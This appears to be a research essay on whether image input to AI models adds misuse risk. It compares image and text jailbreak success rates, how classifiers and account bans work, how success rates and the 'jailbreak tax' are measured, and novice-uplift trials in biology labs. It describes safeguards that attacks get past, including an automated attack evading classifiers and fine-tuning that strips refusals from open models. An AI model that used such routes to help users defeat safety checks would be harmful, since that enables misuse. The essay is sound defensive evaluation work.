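OpenAI runs its image and jailbreak tests without the safeguards that surround the model in ordinary use, to check that the model behaves acceptably by itself. In a product, classifiers can also block a harmful answer, and a user who seeks one can lose their account. The developer's standing instructions to the model can also affect how it responds. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the instructions in Anthropic's own chat app than through its programming interface alone.

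Azulay and colleagues tested a small classifier (0.6 billion parameters) on the answers produced by one of their image attacks. It flagged most of the harmful answers and rarely flagged refusals. But refusals are an easy test of false alarms. A better test would use harmless, detailed answers on related subjects, which a crude filter might block.

Such a filter can make an image attack much less important even if the attack stays just as effective relative to text. Suppose the filter catches 90% of harmful answers from either channel (an invented figure). The Haiku attack would then succeed 4.1% of the time through images and 1.1% through text. Images would still be almost four times as effective, but the difference would fall from 30 percentage points to three. Marginal risk depends on that difference, so testing the model alone could greatly overstate the risk that images add.

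Account checks matter because attackers often need several attempts. On the first attempt, the Haiku attack succeeded 15.1% of the time through an image and 4.4% through text, well below the rates for five attempts. A company that notices the first four suspicious requests may prevent the fifth. *GPT-6 Astra*, a 2026 commentary on OpenAI's system card posted on the forum LessWrong, emphasizes this kind of outside monitoring most. It argues that a determined user will jailbreak Astra but may be unable to avoid getting caught.

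### How companies screen pictures

According to the GPT‑4V system card, in 2023 OpenAI looked for jailbreaks written inside pictures by using software to extract the text, then scoring it much as it would score a typed message. This closed an obvious gap, but it could not detect a request that depended on what the picture showed, because the software read only text.

Companies now also use classifiers that examine the picture itself. For its image generator, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, OpenAI says it uses classifiers to block unsuitable input images and also analyzes the image and the user's request together. The combined check is needed because each part may look harmless alone. For example, a photograph of a front door with the question "How do I open this?" might come from a burglar. Some classifiers have a single purpose, such as one that detects images of child sexual abuse, whose model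 card is listed on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page.

The generator's safeguards show what is technically possible, but a chat assistant may use different ones. Some of the fast classifiers that first check each Astra conversation use the model's activations. If Astra processes visual and text tokens in the same layers, as open models do, such a classifier could recognise a virology question in either a sentence or a photograph. It might still do worse with photographs if its developers trained it mostly on typed conversations, which would repeat the weakness in refusal training.

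Developers also have to decide what to do when a classifier is unsure. Anthropic sets its classifiers with a safety margin, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and it made the margin wider for Claude Fable 5 than for previous models. A wider margin should help against pictures whose meaning is hard to determine, but it also leads Anthropic to block more harmless requests or, under Fable 5's biology safeguards, pass them to a less capable model. For example, a student who photographs a microbiology textbook page may get a worse answer because the page looks ambiguous.

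### The missing measurement

The published tests leave out the comparison that matters most for the argument, which is the chance of getting past the safeguards with text versus with images. To measure it, testers would write requests on dual-use subjects, such as virology and software security, and spend equal time trying to get each one answered through text and through images. They would attack the complete production system, with its classifiers and account bans working, and specialists would grade the answers.

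SecureBio's test of Astra covered biology and used the safeguards, but its published refusal rate does not separate images from text. Azulay and colleagues separated the two, but they used a general collection of harmful requests and studied the models' answers, not the full set of defences around a product.

OpenAI has also paid for extensive testing of the system as a whole. Four private organisations looked for jailbreaks in Astra and found none that met the company's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that produced help with software exploits, and the company then added protections against them. The published findings cover the system's overall performance and include no separate result for images, so they are compatible with images being the easiest way past the safeguards or making no difference.

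Strong safeguards make text and image attacks harder to compare because few attacks succeed. Suppose text attacks succeed 2% of the time and image attacks 4%. A study would need about 1,140 independent attempts of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. With only 100 of each, it would probably miss the difference, even though using images doubled the attacker's chance of success.

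An outside team would struggle to make more than 2,000 attempts before the developer banned its accounts, so the study probably needs the developer's cooperation. OpenAI already gives some outside testers an interface that shows which stage of the safeguards blocked an attempt. With that access, a team could find out whether a picture gets through the first check more often than a typed request, and whether the later checks then stop it.

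## How useful is what an attack gets out?

The success rates in the image experiments measure how often an attack gets an answer that a grader accepts. We learn much less from them about how useful the answer is, which is *u* in the formula for marginal risk. Many researchers who test jailbreaks have measured only the success rate, *s*.

### What a success rate counts

An attack success rate is the share of test requests on which an attack succeeded. Researchers choose the requests, the number of attempts allowed, and the grader (the person or program that judges each answer). Each of these choices can change the rate, even if the model stays the same.

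Some of the requests are harmless. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined 160 prompts that another team had written to break the usage policies of large AI companies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. The other team had reported success rates of 31% to 52% on these prompts, depending on the model, before applying any attack. Chouldechova and colleagues found that an answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts about political activity.

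Researchers often count a request as a success if any attempt on it works, so the success rate also depends on how many attempts are made. If each attempt independently has a chance *p* of working, the chance that at least one of *K* attempts works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* at 1%, this is about 60% after 90 attempts and 98% after 392. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study in which researchers allowed their own method 392 answers per request and a rival method one, then concluded that their own was more effective.

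The crudest kind of grader searches an answer for stock refusal phrases and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight kinds of attack on three small open-weight models and compared this grader with stricter ones. For attacks that relied on translation, the phrase search gave a success rate of 96.0%, while an AI grader that rated how specific and convincing the answers were gave 2.7% (4 of 150). The team read 50 of the answers, all from one model, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

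Graders can also err in the other direction. A third grader, a trained classifier, found no successes for one attack to which the AI grader gave a 37.3% success rate. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent labels for the answers, so they could not tell which grader was right.

Even a fairly accurate grader can overstate an attack's success rate when real successes are rare. Suppose 2% of answers are truly harmful, and a grader catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. The measured success rate will be 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 98% = 11.6%, and more than four-fifths of those counted successes will be mistakes.

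Grading errors can distort comparisons too. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems have the same true rate of 50%, and a grader is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the grader makes different kinds of mistake on each system. The same could happen when comparing image and text attacks if the two produce different styles of answer.

### From 100 successes to three useful answers

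Suppose an attacker uses a jailbreak on 100 forbidden questions and the model never refuses. Specialists then read the answers and apply a series of checks, discarding any answer that fails one. The numbers are invented.

| Check | Answers left |
|---|---|
| The model did not refuse | 100 |
| The answer addresses the question | 64 |
| It is specific enough to act on | 35 |
| It is correct | 18 |
| It is hard to find elsewhere | 3 |

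A phrase search would give a success rate of 100%, but only three answers give the attacker something new. The attacker may also struggle to find those three, because 17 of the 35 specific answers are wrong and someone who needed to ask may not be able to tell which.

### Do jailbreaks make answers worse?

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce an attack with a published success rate of 43% on GPT-4, and got mostly empty or incoherent text. They responded by building StrongREJECT, a test with 313 forbidden questions and a grader that scores each answer from 0 to 1:

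score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

StrongREJECT scores a refusal as zero. For any other answer, an AI model rates how specific and how convincing it is, and the score is the average of the two. Among several graders compared with human ratings of 1,361 answers, a phrase search rated the answers too high by 0.48 on average, and StrongREJECT by only 0.01.

Souly and colleagues then tried 37 attacks on three models, including GPT-4o, and most attacks scored low. An attacker who used the best attack for each question would still have averaged at least 0.95 on every model.

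StrongREJECT checks little beyond the third row of the table, because a convincing answer can be wrong. It does not check novelty. Souly and colleagues chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, partly so that publishing the answers would do no harm. An attack could therefore get a perfect score while providing almost no uplift.

A low score can mean that the model refused or that the attack made its answers worse. To separate these effects, the team tested the attacks on a model without safety training, which would answer anyway, and on GPT-4o with harmless exam questions. In both tests, the attacks that best overcame refusals tended to lower answer quality.

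Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss more precisely. Even an expert who reads a dangerous answer cannot tell how good it would have been without the attack. The team therefore used questions with known answers and made models treat them as forbidden. They instructed or trained Llama models to refuse questions on biology or mathematics. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school arithmetic problems to mention things like bombs, which was enough to make the model refuse most of them. Then they attacked the models and checked the answers. They defined the jailbreak tax as the share of accuracy that the attack destroys:

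tax = (accuracy without attack − accuracy with attack) / accuracy without attack

If an attack lowers a model's accuracy from 80% to 60%, the tax is 25%, because the model has lost a quarter of its original accuracy. Accuracy under attack counts only the questions the model answered, so refusals after a weak attack do not increase the tax.

Across eight attacks, the loss of accuracy ranged from almost nothing to 92%. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, some attacks got an answer more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between how often an attack worked and how much it reduced accuracy. Among Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, the larger models did not lose less accuracy.

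### Newer models lose less

Size made little difference within that family, but a later Anthropic study, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found that more capable models lose much less accuracy under attack. The researchers applied 28 attacks to five Claude models and tested them on harmless biology questions. The weakest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, with its reasoning set to maximum, lost 7.7%. Even under attack, Opus 4.6 beat an unattacked Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all five sets of questions.

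Zhu and colleagues may disagree with Nikolić and colleagues partly because they tested different attacks. The attacks that reduced accuracy most in Nikolić and colleagues' tests used a second AI model to rewrite the request, which may have made the question harder to answer correctly. Zhu and colleagues included no attacks of that kind. Most of theirs disguised the request, and stronger models were better at interpreting it.

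The loss also depended on the task. Across all the models, it averaged 12.0% on the questions that needed the least reasoning and 21.8% on those that needed the most. In a preliminary test where a version of Opus 4.6 carried out a task over many steps, the loss was 40%. An attacker therefore loses little by using a jailbreak to get facts from a strong model, but may lose much more when using one to make the model carry out a task.

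Most of the 28 attacks cannot get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so the average includes many attacks that would fail in practice. The exception was an automated attack, which evaded the classifiers on at least 92% of 25 harmful test prompts and made Opus 4.6 lose only about 2% of its accuracy. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers stop relying on jailbreaks to make answers worse. That seems right, even though they tested only Claude models and assumed that results on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones.

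The invented example of marginal risk shows how much the tax can matter. In that example, picture attacks on the hosted assistant were worth 0.15 and a weak open-weight model was worth 0.10, so vision added 0.05. If accuracy stands in for usefulness, a tax of 33.1% cuts the value of the picture attack to 0.10, and vision adds nothing. A tax of 7.7% cuts it to 0.14, and vision still adds 0.04.

None of these studies measured how much image attacks degrade a model's answers. A request that a model has to work out from a picture resembles a disguised text request, so stronger models' answers probably degrade less with both. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues fairly described the advice from their image attacks as poor, but it is no longer safe to assume that such attacks produce poor advice.

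### What novices could do with an assistant

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured more directly how much AI models help people, which a model's accuracy on a test does not show. The study gave eight sets of biosecurity-relevant computer tasks to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Some had access to AI models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4. The control group could use the internet but not AI models, and had to avoid the AI summaries in search results.

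Ten participants, mostly from fields such as English, psychology and film, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. They did the longer coding tasks, and each worked in only one condition. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest task.

Overall, access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, making the AI group about three and a half times as accurate. Zhang and colleagues put the figure at 4.16 times, but the margin of error they give is for an odds ratio, which slightly exaggerates the difference.

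| Test | Novices without AI | Novices with AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | 0.310 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 | 0.222 |
| Long-Form Virology | 0.582 | 0.534 | Not available |

The roughly fourfold gain was on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which has multiple-choice questions about practical work with pathogens. The control group could search the internet, so this is real uplift on the test, and it suggests that the models offered something hard to find elsewhere. However, the result comes from only ten people, and some of the study's participants had experience testing AI models or writing prompts for them. The comparison with experts also favours the novices, because they had up to 90 minutes per question and the experts had 15 to 30.

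Long-Form Virology was the only set without a significant gain. Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key scientific paper for this task, which they suggest removed much of the work of finding information. If they are right, the uplift from an assistant depends heavily on what a person already has, and may be small for someone with the right paper.

On many of the tests, the AI models did better alone than the novices did with them. In molecular biology, the best model scored 0.492 alone, while the novices with AI scored 0.253. When novices with AI said they were 100% sure of an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time. The study may understate what more experienced users could gain from the same models.

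### What participants said about safeguards

Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of the participants with AI had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. They conclude that current safety techniques "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use in realistic situations.

The 89.6% figure is weaker evidence for this than it appears. It comes from notes that participants wrote after each task, which an AI model then searched for signs of difficulty with safeguards. The suggested topics for the notes included moments when a model was unhelpful or frustrating, but did not mention safeguards. The 89.6% includes everyone who left the subject out, and someone who met a refusal, rephrased the question and carried on might never have written it down.

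When the team gave the Long-Form Virology task directly to four models, two refused most or all of it. The participants used models from 2025, so their experience is weak evidence about the safeguards around GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

### Knowledge and action

All the tasks in this study were done on a computer, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the gains would carry over to a laboratory. A person can choose the right answer about why an experiment failed without having the skill to run the experiment. Evidence on physical work is more limited. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which access to AI did not help more novices complete the main laboratory tasks, though few people in either group did.

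The computer study supports the narrower conclusion that AI models available in 2025 could give novices technical knowledge they had trouble finding online. Kapoor and colleagues noted that access to information may not be the main obstacle to a biological attack. Still, Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons.

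### Questions that need no attack

A misuser may not need a jailbreak, because a student or vaccine researcher might ask the same dual-use question in the same words. The novice study is consistent with this. Its participants were working on test questions and had no harmful purpose to hide, and most left no record of trouble with safeguards.

Public assistants may be riskier than jailbreak tests suggest, because a model could refuse every openly harmful request in a test and still give a misuser much of the same knowledge in response to ordinary questions. Attack success rates, whether high or low, are weak evidence of how much harm a model enables.

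But it also weakens the argument about vision. If the assistant almost always answers a question when it is typed politely, that question's *s* is already close to 1, and an image that gets past the safeguards cannot improve on it. Image attacks can add risk by this route only for questions that the assistant would refuse in any innocent wording.

Claude Fable 5.1's safeguards block some biology and cybersecurity tasks, so a polite request for one of them should fail even if it comes from an honest researcher. Some requests reveal their purpose through the details they need to include. A long series of questions can look suspicious even when each one is innocent.

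How much image attacks matter then depends on how essential the blocked answers are. Suppose a harmful plan involves ten questions, eight of which the assistant answers when asked openly. The other two need a jailbreak, which works 5% of the time through text and 15% through pictures, as in the earlier example. With one independent attempt at each, an attacker gets an average of 8.1 answers using text and only slightly more, 8.3, using pictures. But if the plan fails without all ten answers, the chance of getting them is nine times as high with pictures (2.25%) as with text (0.25%).

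## Does image input give help that text could not?

A photograph could help a misuser, even if it does nothing to weaken an assistant's safeguards, by giving the model information that the user could not have put into words. The model might then give a better answer than it would to any typed question. The misuser often needs no jailbreak, because a request for help with a failed experiment can look innocent.

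For some tasks, such as working out where someone took a photograph, image input gives help that is hard to get by typing. The main trials in laboratory work, where the possible harm is much greater, did not compare the same model with and without images, so the size of any gain from images is uncertain.

### What a novice cannot describe

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to write down. A baker can feel when dough has been kneaded enough, but a recipe that says "until smooth and elastic" is little use to someone who has never felt it. Biology also depends on tacit knowledge. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that AI can make biological information easier for non-experts to access, but that their limited tacit knowledge and experimental skills remain significant barriers.

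When something goes wrong, a novice may not know which visible details matter. A beginner whose loaf comes out heavy might type "my bread didn't rise" and leave out the large holes under the crust, which would suggest to an experienced baker that the dough needed more time. A photograph would show the holes even if the beginner hadn't noticed them. An expert could have typed "dense crumb, large holes under the crust" and not needed the photograph. Image input should therefore help novices more than experts, at least with visible problems.

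The right comparison is between the photograph and the best description the user could have typed. In the formula for marginal risk, an option's value is the chance of getting past the safeguards (*s*) times the usefulness of the answer (*u*). If *s* is the same either way, the photograph adds:

*s* × (*u* with the photograph − *u* with a description)

For an innocent-looking question, *s* is close to 1, so almost all of the improvement in the answer counts.

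A photograph only helps the model understand the problem, and the user still has to carry out the advice by hand. For example, a beginning baker who learns that the dough needed more time still has to judge when the next batch is ready.

### The virology troubleshooting test

OpenAI tests whether its models can work out why virology experiments fail, using 322 questions from SecureBio. Virologists who had doctorates or were studying for them wrote and reviewed the questions. Each question describes a laboratory problem in detail, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. A model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. A random guess has a 1 in 16 chance of being right on a question with four statements, and a 1 in 1,024 chance on one with ten.

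The 36 virologists SecureBio recruited to take the test averaged 22.1%. OpenAI uses a threshold of 31%, its estimate of the 80th-percentile score among experts. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.78%.

That score counts refusals as wrong answers, so it could understate a model's knowledge. OpenAI therefore also reports a refusal-adjusted score, which counts every refusal as correct. Astra's adjusted score is 63.11%, a deliberately cautious upper estimate of its knowledge. The gap between the two scores implies that Astra refused about 7% of the questions. A third method is to leave out refusals and score only the remaining questions.

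| How the score treats refusals | Astra's score |
|---|---|
| Counts them as wrong | 55.78% |
| Leaves them out | About 60.2% (calculated from the other two) |
| Counts them as correct | 63.11% |

SecureBio used the third method in its own test of a pre-release version of Astra and got 57.8%, the highest score it had seen.

All of these scores are far above the threshold, so how refusals are counted makes little difference. It matters much more on another OpenAI test, which has 60 questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting and a threshold of 80%. Astra scored 63.33% with refusals counted as wrong and 90% with them counted as correct.

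None of these figures measures what Astra gains from seeing the images. Only some of the virology questions include an image, and OpenAI reports a single score for the whole set. If half of them did, for example, Astra could score 56% overall by getting 56% on both halves, or 72% on the text-only questions and 40% on those with images. Even a high score on the image questions would not show that the images helped, because the written description might be enough to answer them. To measure the gain, someone would have to remove the images, test Astra again and compare the scores.

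### Tests with only text or only pictures

Models had already overtaken experts on virology questions without images. In *LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks* (Justen, 2025), the best model, OpenAI's o3, did about twice as well as expert virologists on a text-only subset of SecureBio's questions. Astra's lead over the experts is therefore weak evidence that its usefulness comes from vision.

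OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench also suggests that much of this knowledge can be tested in writing. Scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 procedures they had used, then wrote three questions about each, describing a mistake and the failed result. Astra scored 48.44%, or 63.46% with refusals counted as correct, against a threshold of 36.4%. But experts chose which details to include in these questions, while a novice with a failed experiment has to choose them alone. A photograph might help most in that situation.

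Amazon has tested image understanding in chemistry more directly, using 105 chemicals that experts classed as dangerous, safe or contested (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*). The experts paired each chemical with drawings of its structure, some of poor quality. The model had to recognise the chemical, judge the hazard, and either answer accurately or refuse. Nova 2.0 Lite's accuracy was between that of two other Amazon models, and it handled dangerous requests more safely than one of them, Nova Premier.

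Identifying a chemical from a drawing is harder than it may sound, and GPT‑4V made basic errors with such drawings in 2023. But Krishna and colleagues do not report how the models did when given the chemical's name instead of a drawing. Anyone who knows the name can type it, so the ability to read a drawing helps only someone who has the drawing and does not know what it represents.

Amazon also commissioned an independent study of uplift with nearly 800 participants. It found that the model fell below Amazon's overall threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk but meaningfully improved the technical quality of radiological plans. Amazon then strengthened its filters and monitoring. Krishna and colleagues do not say whether images contributed to the improvement.

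Clear drawings are also easier to interpret than most of what a novice would photograph. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces a test that uses raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks. It points out that everyday work involves failed experiments and ambiguous images, which tests based on figures from scientific papers may miss.

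### The Active Site trial

A model can do well on all these tests and still be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site ran a large trial to measure how much AI models helped.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* gives the full results of a trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training, but nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The models ran without external safety classifiers, so these cannot explain the results.

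Three of the five tasks formed a core series that stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to keep human cells alive over several generations, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language summary, gives the success rate for each task.

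| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring very small amounts of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA, a genetic material (extension) | 7% | 10% |

The clearest sign of uplift was in cell culture, where 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant (P = 0.025). Both results come from one-sided tests, which look only for a benefit, and the team did not correct for testing several tasks. The results suggest uplift but are not strong evidence of it.

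People with AI also got further in the tasks they did not finish. The team divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them.

After seeing how few people had succeeded, the team combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI would make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI somewhat lowering the success rate or more than doubling it. The best guess is a modest benefit, much smaller than the gain Zhang and colleagues found on computer tasks.

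The result for the core sequence is weak evidence against uplift because the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (a rise from 6.6% to about 12.4%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

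### Image uploads in the trial

In the trial, participants with access to AI could upload photographs of their work, and 60% uploaded at least one image. The true share may be higher, because the team could not export files from Anthropic's Claude models, which generated about a quarter of the AI output, so the count leaves them out.

The team found no sign that people who uploaded more images were more likely to succeed at cell culture. The odds ratio was 0.95 (95% interval 0.59 to 1.52) for an increase in uploads of one standard deviation, a measure of how much participants typically varied. A ratio of 1 would mean no relation. For someone with a 69% chance of success, that many extra uploads could go with a chance anywhere from about 57% to 77%, so the result doesn't rule out a useful benefit or a considerable harm.

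Even a precise result would have shown only an association between uploads and success, because participants chose how many images to upload, and those whose cells were dying had more reason to ask for help. Suppose 30 participants have healthy cells, upload few photographs and succeed 80% of the time. Another 30 have unhealthy cells and upload many photographs, which raises their success rate from 60% to 80%. The data would show no relation between uploads and success, even though six more people succeeded because of the photographs.

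Photographs could also look more useful than they were, because more committed participants might upload more images and succeed more often for other reasons. To isolate the effect of image input, the team would have had to give some participants the same models with image input switched off.

Participants' total use of the models did not clearly predict success at cell culture either. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR, which evaluates AI models, noted that 40% of participants never uploaded an image. The co-author suspected that more data would be needed to learn whether uploading images helps.

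### Wrong advice and the need for demonstrations

According to METR, o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities before the trial began. Participants had access to o3, but its knowledge did not give them a large advantage.

SecureBio and the research organisation RAND analysed participants' conversations with the models and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). This suggests that a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier.

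Image input would not have corrected all of this advice. In the DNA task, for example, the models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A DNA sequence is a string of letters that a user can paste in as text, so a photograph would have added little. Rodriguez and colleagues also give examples of choices that a mid-2025 model got wrong and a 2026 model gets right. A new trial might therefore find more uplift even if nobody uploaded an image.

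Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Active Site's researchers suggest that demonstrations may be better than text for teaching skills such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. This supports the idea that visual information matters in a laboratory, but image input gives that information to the model rather than to the learner. An assistant that could see a beginner's cells but reply only in writing would still lack much of what makes a video useful.

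### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier and much smaller pilot trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. The trial began with an assistant that could see images, then switched to one that participants used only through text.

The team first gave volunteers a version of ChatGPT that accepted video, speech and text, expecting video and spoken instructions to suit beginners. But people generally found it distracting and ended up relying on the written instructions. Some had trouble getting the camera to show their workspace. The model also repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button that the equipment did not have.

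For the trial, the team switched to typed questions and a different OpenAI model, o1. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a particular protein, a common but complex procedure. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use o1. An expert could give brief help to anyone who got stuck.

| Result | Internet only | Internet and o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the procedure on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
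| Completed it within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Completed it, and a laboratory test confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The final difference was one person, so we can learn almost nothing from the trial about how large the uplift was. Romero-Severson and colleagues presented it as a pilot and concluded that researchers can measure this kind of uplift but need more participants.

The problem with the red button seemed to disappear after the switch, but the team had changed both the model and the way people used it, so this is not good evidence that image input made the assistant worse. The early version did fail to recognise the equipment in front of the user, a task that a camera ought to make easier. Romero-Severson and colleagues still believe that vision, video and voice will probably be essential to an assistant that guides low-skilled people through laboratory work. That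 becomes more plausible as models get better at interpreting images.

By September 2026, the evidence was not much clearer, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still described the findings on uplift in laboratory tasks as mixed.

### Harms that depend on the picture itself

Someone who asks "Where is this?" or "Who is this?" about a picture needs the model to examine it, and a typed description is often a poor substitute. The argument that image input gives help that text could not is much easier to make for such questions than for biology.

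The evidence from 2023 is a poor guide to what assistants can do now. GPT‑4V could usually locate a photograph no more precisely than the city, and it refused most requests to identify people. Current models interpret images far better, so they can probably work out more from the same photograph. Measuring how much more would require testing current assistants, with their safeguards on, using ordinary, unpublished photographs.

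Such tests would also need a fair baseline. In the Active Site trial, the internet-only group could use image search engines to look up unfamiliar equipment, because a real novice would have them too. Someone trying to locate a street from a photograph has the same tools, and if that photograph or a similar one is already online, an image search may find the place without an assistant. A private photograph of an ordinary back garden is harder to locate this way, so an assistant could add more by reasoning from the plants, the roof tiles and part of a road sign.

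A few people are very good at this kind of detective work, but it takes them time. An assistant could make it quick and easy for anyone. Kapoor and colleagues worried about faked sexual images for a similar reason.

A stalker who learns where someone lives also faces fewer obstacles to causing harm than a novice who learns why an experiment failed. The stalker may only need to travel to the address, while the novice still needs materials, practice and many more correct steps. Image input may therefore add more risk of harm to individuals than of mass casualties, even though the argument about dual-use knowledge is mostly about mass casualties.

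Refusing location requests is an awkward defence, because a person sorting a late parent's holiday photographs might ask the same question as a stalker, with an equally ordinary picture. A developer can more easily set a general rule against naming strangers from their faces, but that rule does not cover other clues in an image, such as a school crest on a jumper.

A real case of misuse would support the argument about vision only if the assistant's answer depended on the image and neither a typed description nor an image search would have worked as well. The laboratory trials and developers' tests used volunteers and prepared questions, so they do not provide such a case. They also cannot rule out that one has already happened.

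### An experiment that would settle the question

To measure what vision adds to laboratory work, researchers could randomly assign novices to three groups. The first would have only the internet, the second would also have a text-only AI model, and the third would have the internet and the same model with image input switched on. The difference in success between the two AI groups would be the effect of access to image input. Comparing the text-only group with the internet-only group would show how much the model helps without images.

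Everything else should be the same for both AI groups, including the model version, its safeguards, the training participants receive and their access to video sites. The researchers would also have to stop the text group from sending photographs to another assistant. The people judging the results should not know which group a sample came from, as in the Active Site trial.

The trial should use tasks where visible details matter and a reasonable number of people succeed, such as cell culture. If 69% of the text group succeeded and image input raised this to 79%, the trial would need about 300 people in each AI group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. With groups of about 76, as in the Active Site trial, it could reliably detect only a rise of almost 20 percentage points or more.

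A trial this large would be expensive. According to METR, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, although most of the costs were fixed and finding skilled staff was a bigger obstacle than money. Models would also keep changing during the trial, as happened during the Active Site trial, when developers released four new leading models.

A study would have to choose between measuring the effect of having access to image input and the effect of using it. Suppose 60% of people with access upload an image, and access raises the whole group's success rate by 6 percentage points. If access makes no difference to people who never upload, the average gain among those who do is 10 points. The 6-point figure is the better estimate for the general public, but a determined misuser's gain would probably be closer to 10 points.

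A much cheaper experiment could come first. Researchers could take photographs of failed but harmless experiments and ask a novice and an expert to describe each one in writing. They would then put the same troubleshooting questions to one model in four ways. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| What the model receives with the question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 40% |
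| A novice's description | 46% |
| An expert's description | 58% |
| The photograph | 60% |

With these results, the photograph would add 14 percentage points for a novice but only 2 for an expert. Researchers who removed the pictures without replacing them with descriptions would get a difference of 20 points and overstate the benefit for both, because a real user without image input would try to describe the problem. If novices' descriptions worked almost as well as photographs, there would be much less reason to pay for the laboratory trial.

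## Does the argument survive if open models can be attacked in the same way?

Even if that experiment showed that photographs help novices, a hosted assistant might add no risk, because an open-weight model that reads images could give the same help. The weaker version of this objection is that the same attacks work on open-weight models. The stronger version is that anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, so they don't need an attack.

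### What each version proves

Open models can be attacked in the same way. Qi et al. and Carlini et al. both used open models to make their 2023 attack images. But this proves little, because an attack that works on two models may still get a much better answer from one of them, and an attacker would choose that one.

Good evidence supports the stronger version. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which a few hundred steps of fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) undid refusal training or unlearning at negligible cost.

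Many open models refuse so few harmful requests that someone who wants to misuse them may not need to alter them. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that ten of 13 open models each refused at most 35.9% of 398 high-risk biology requests that a model should refuse.

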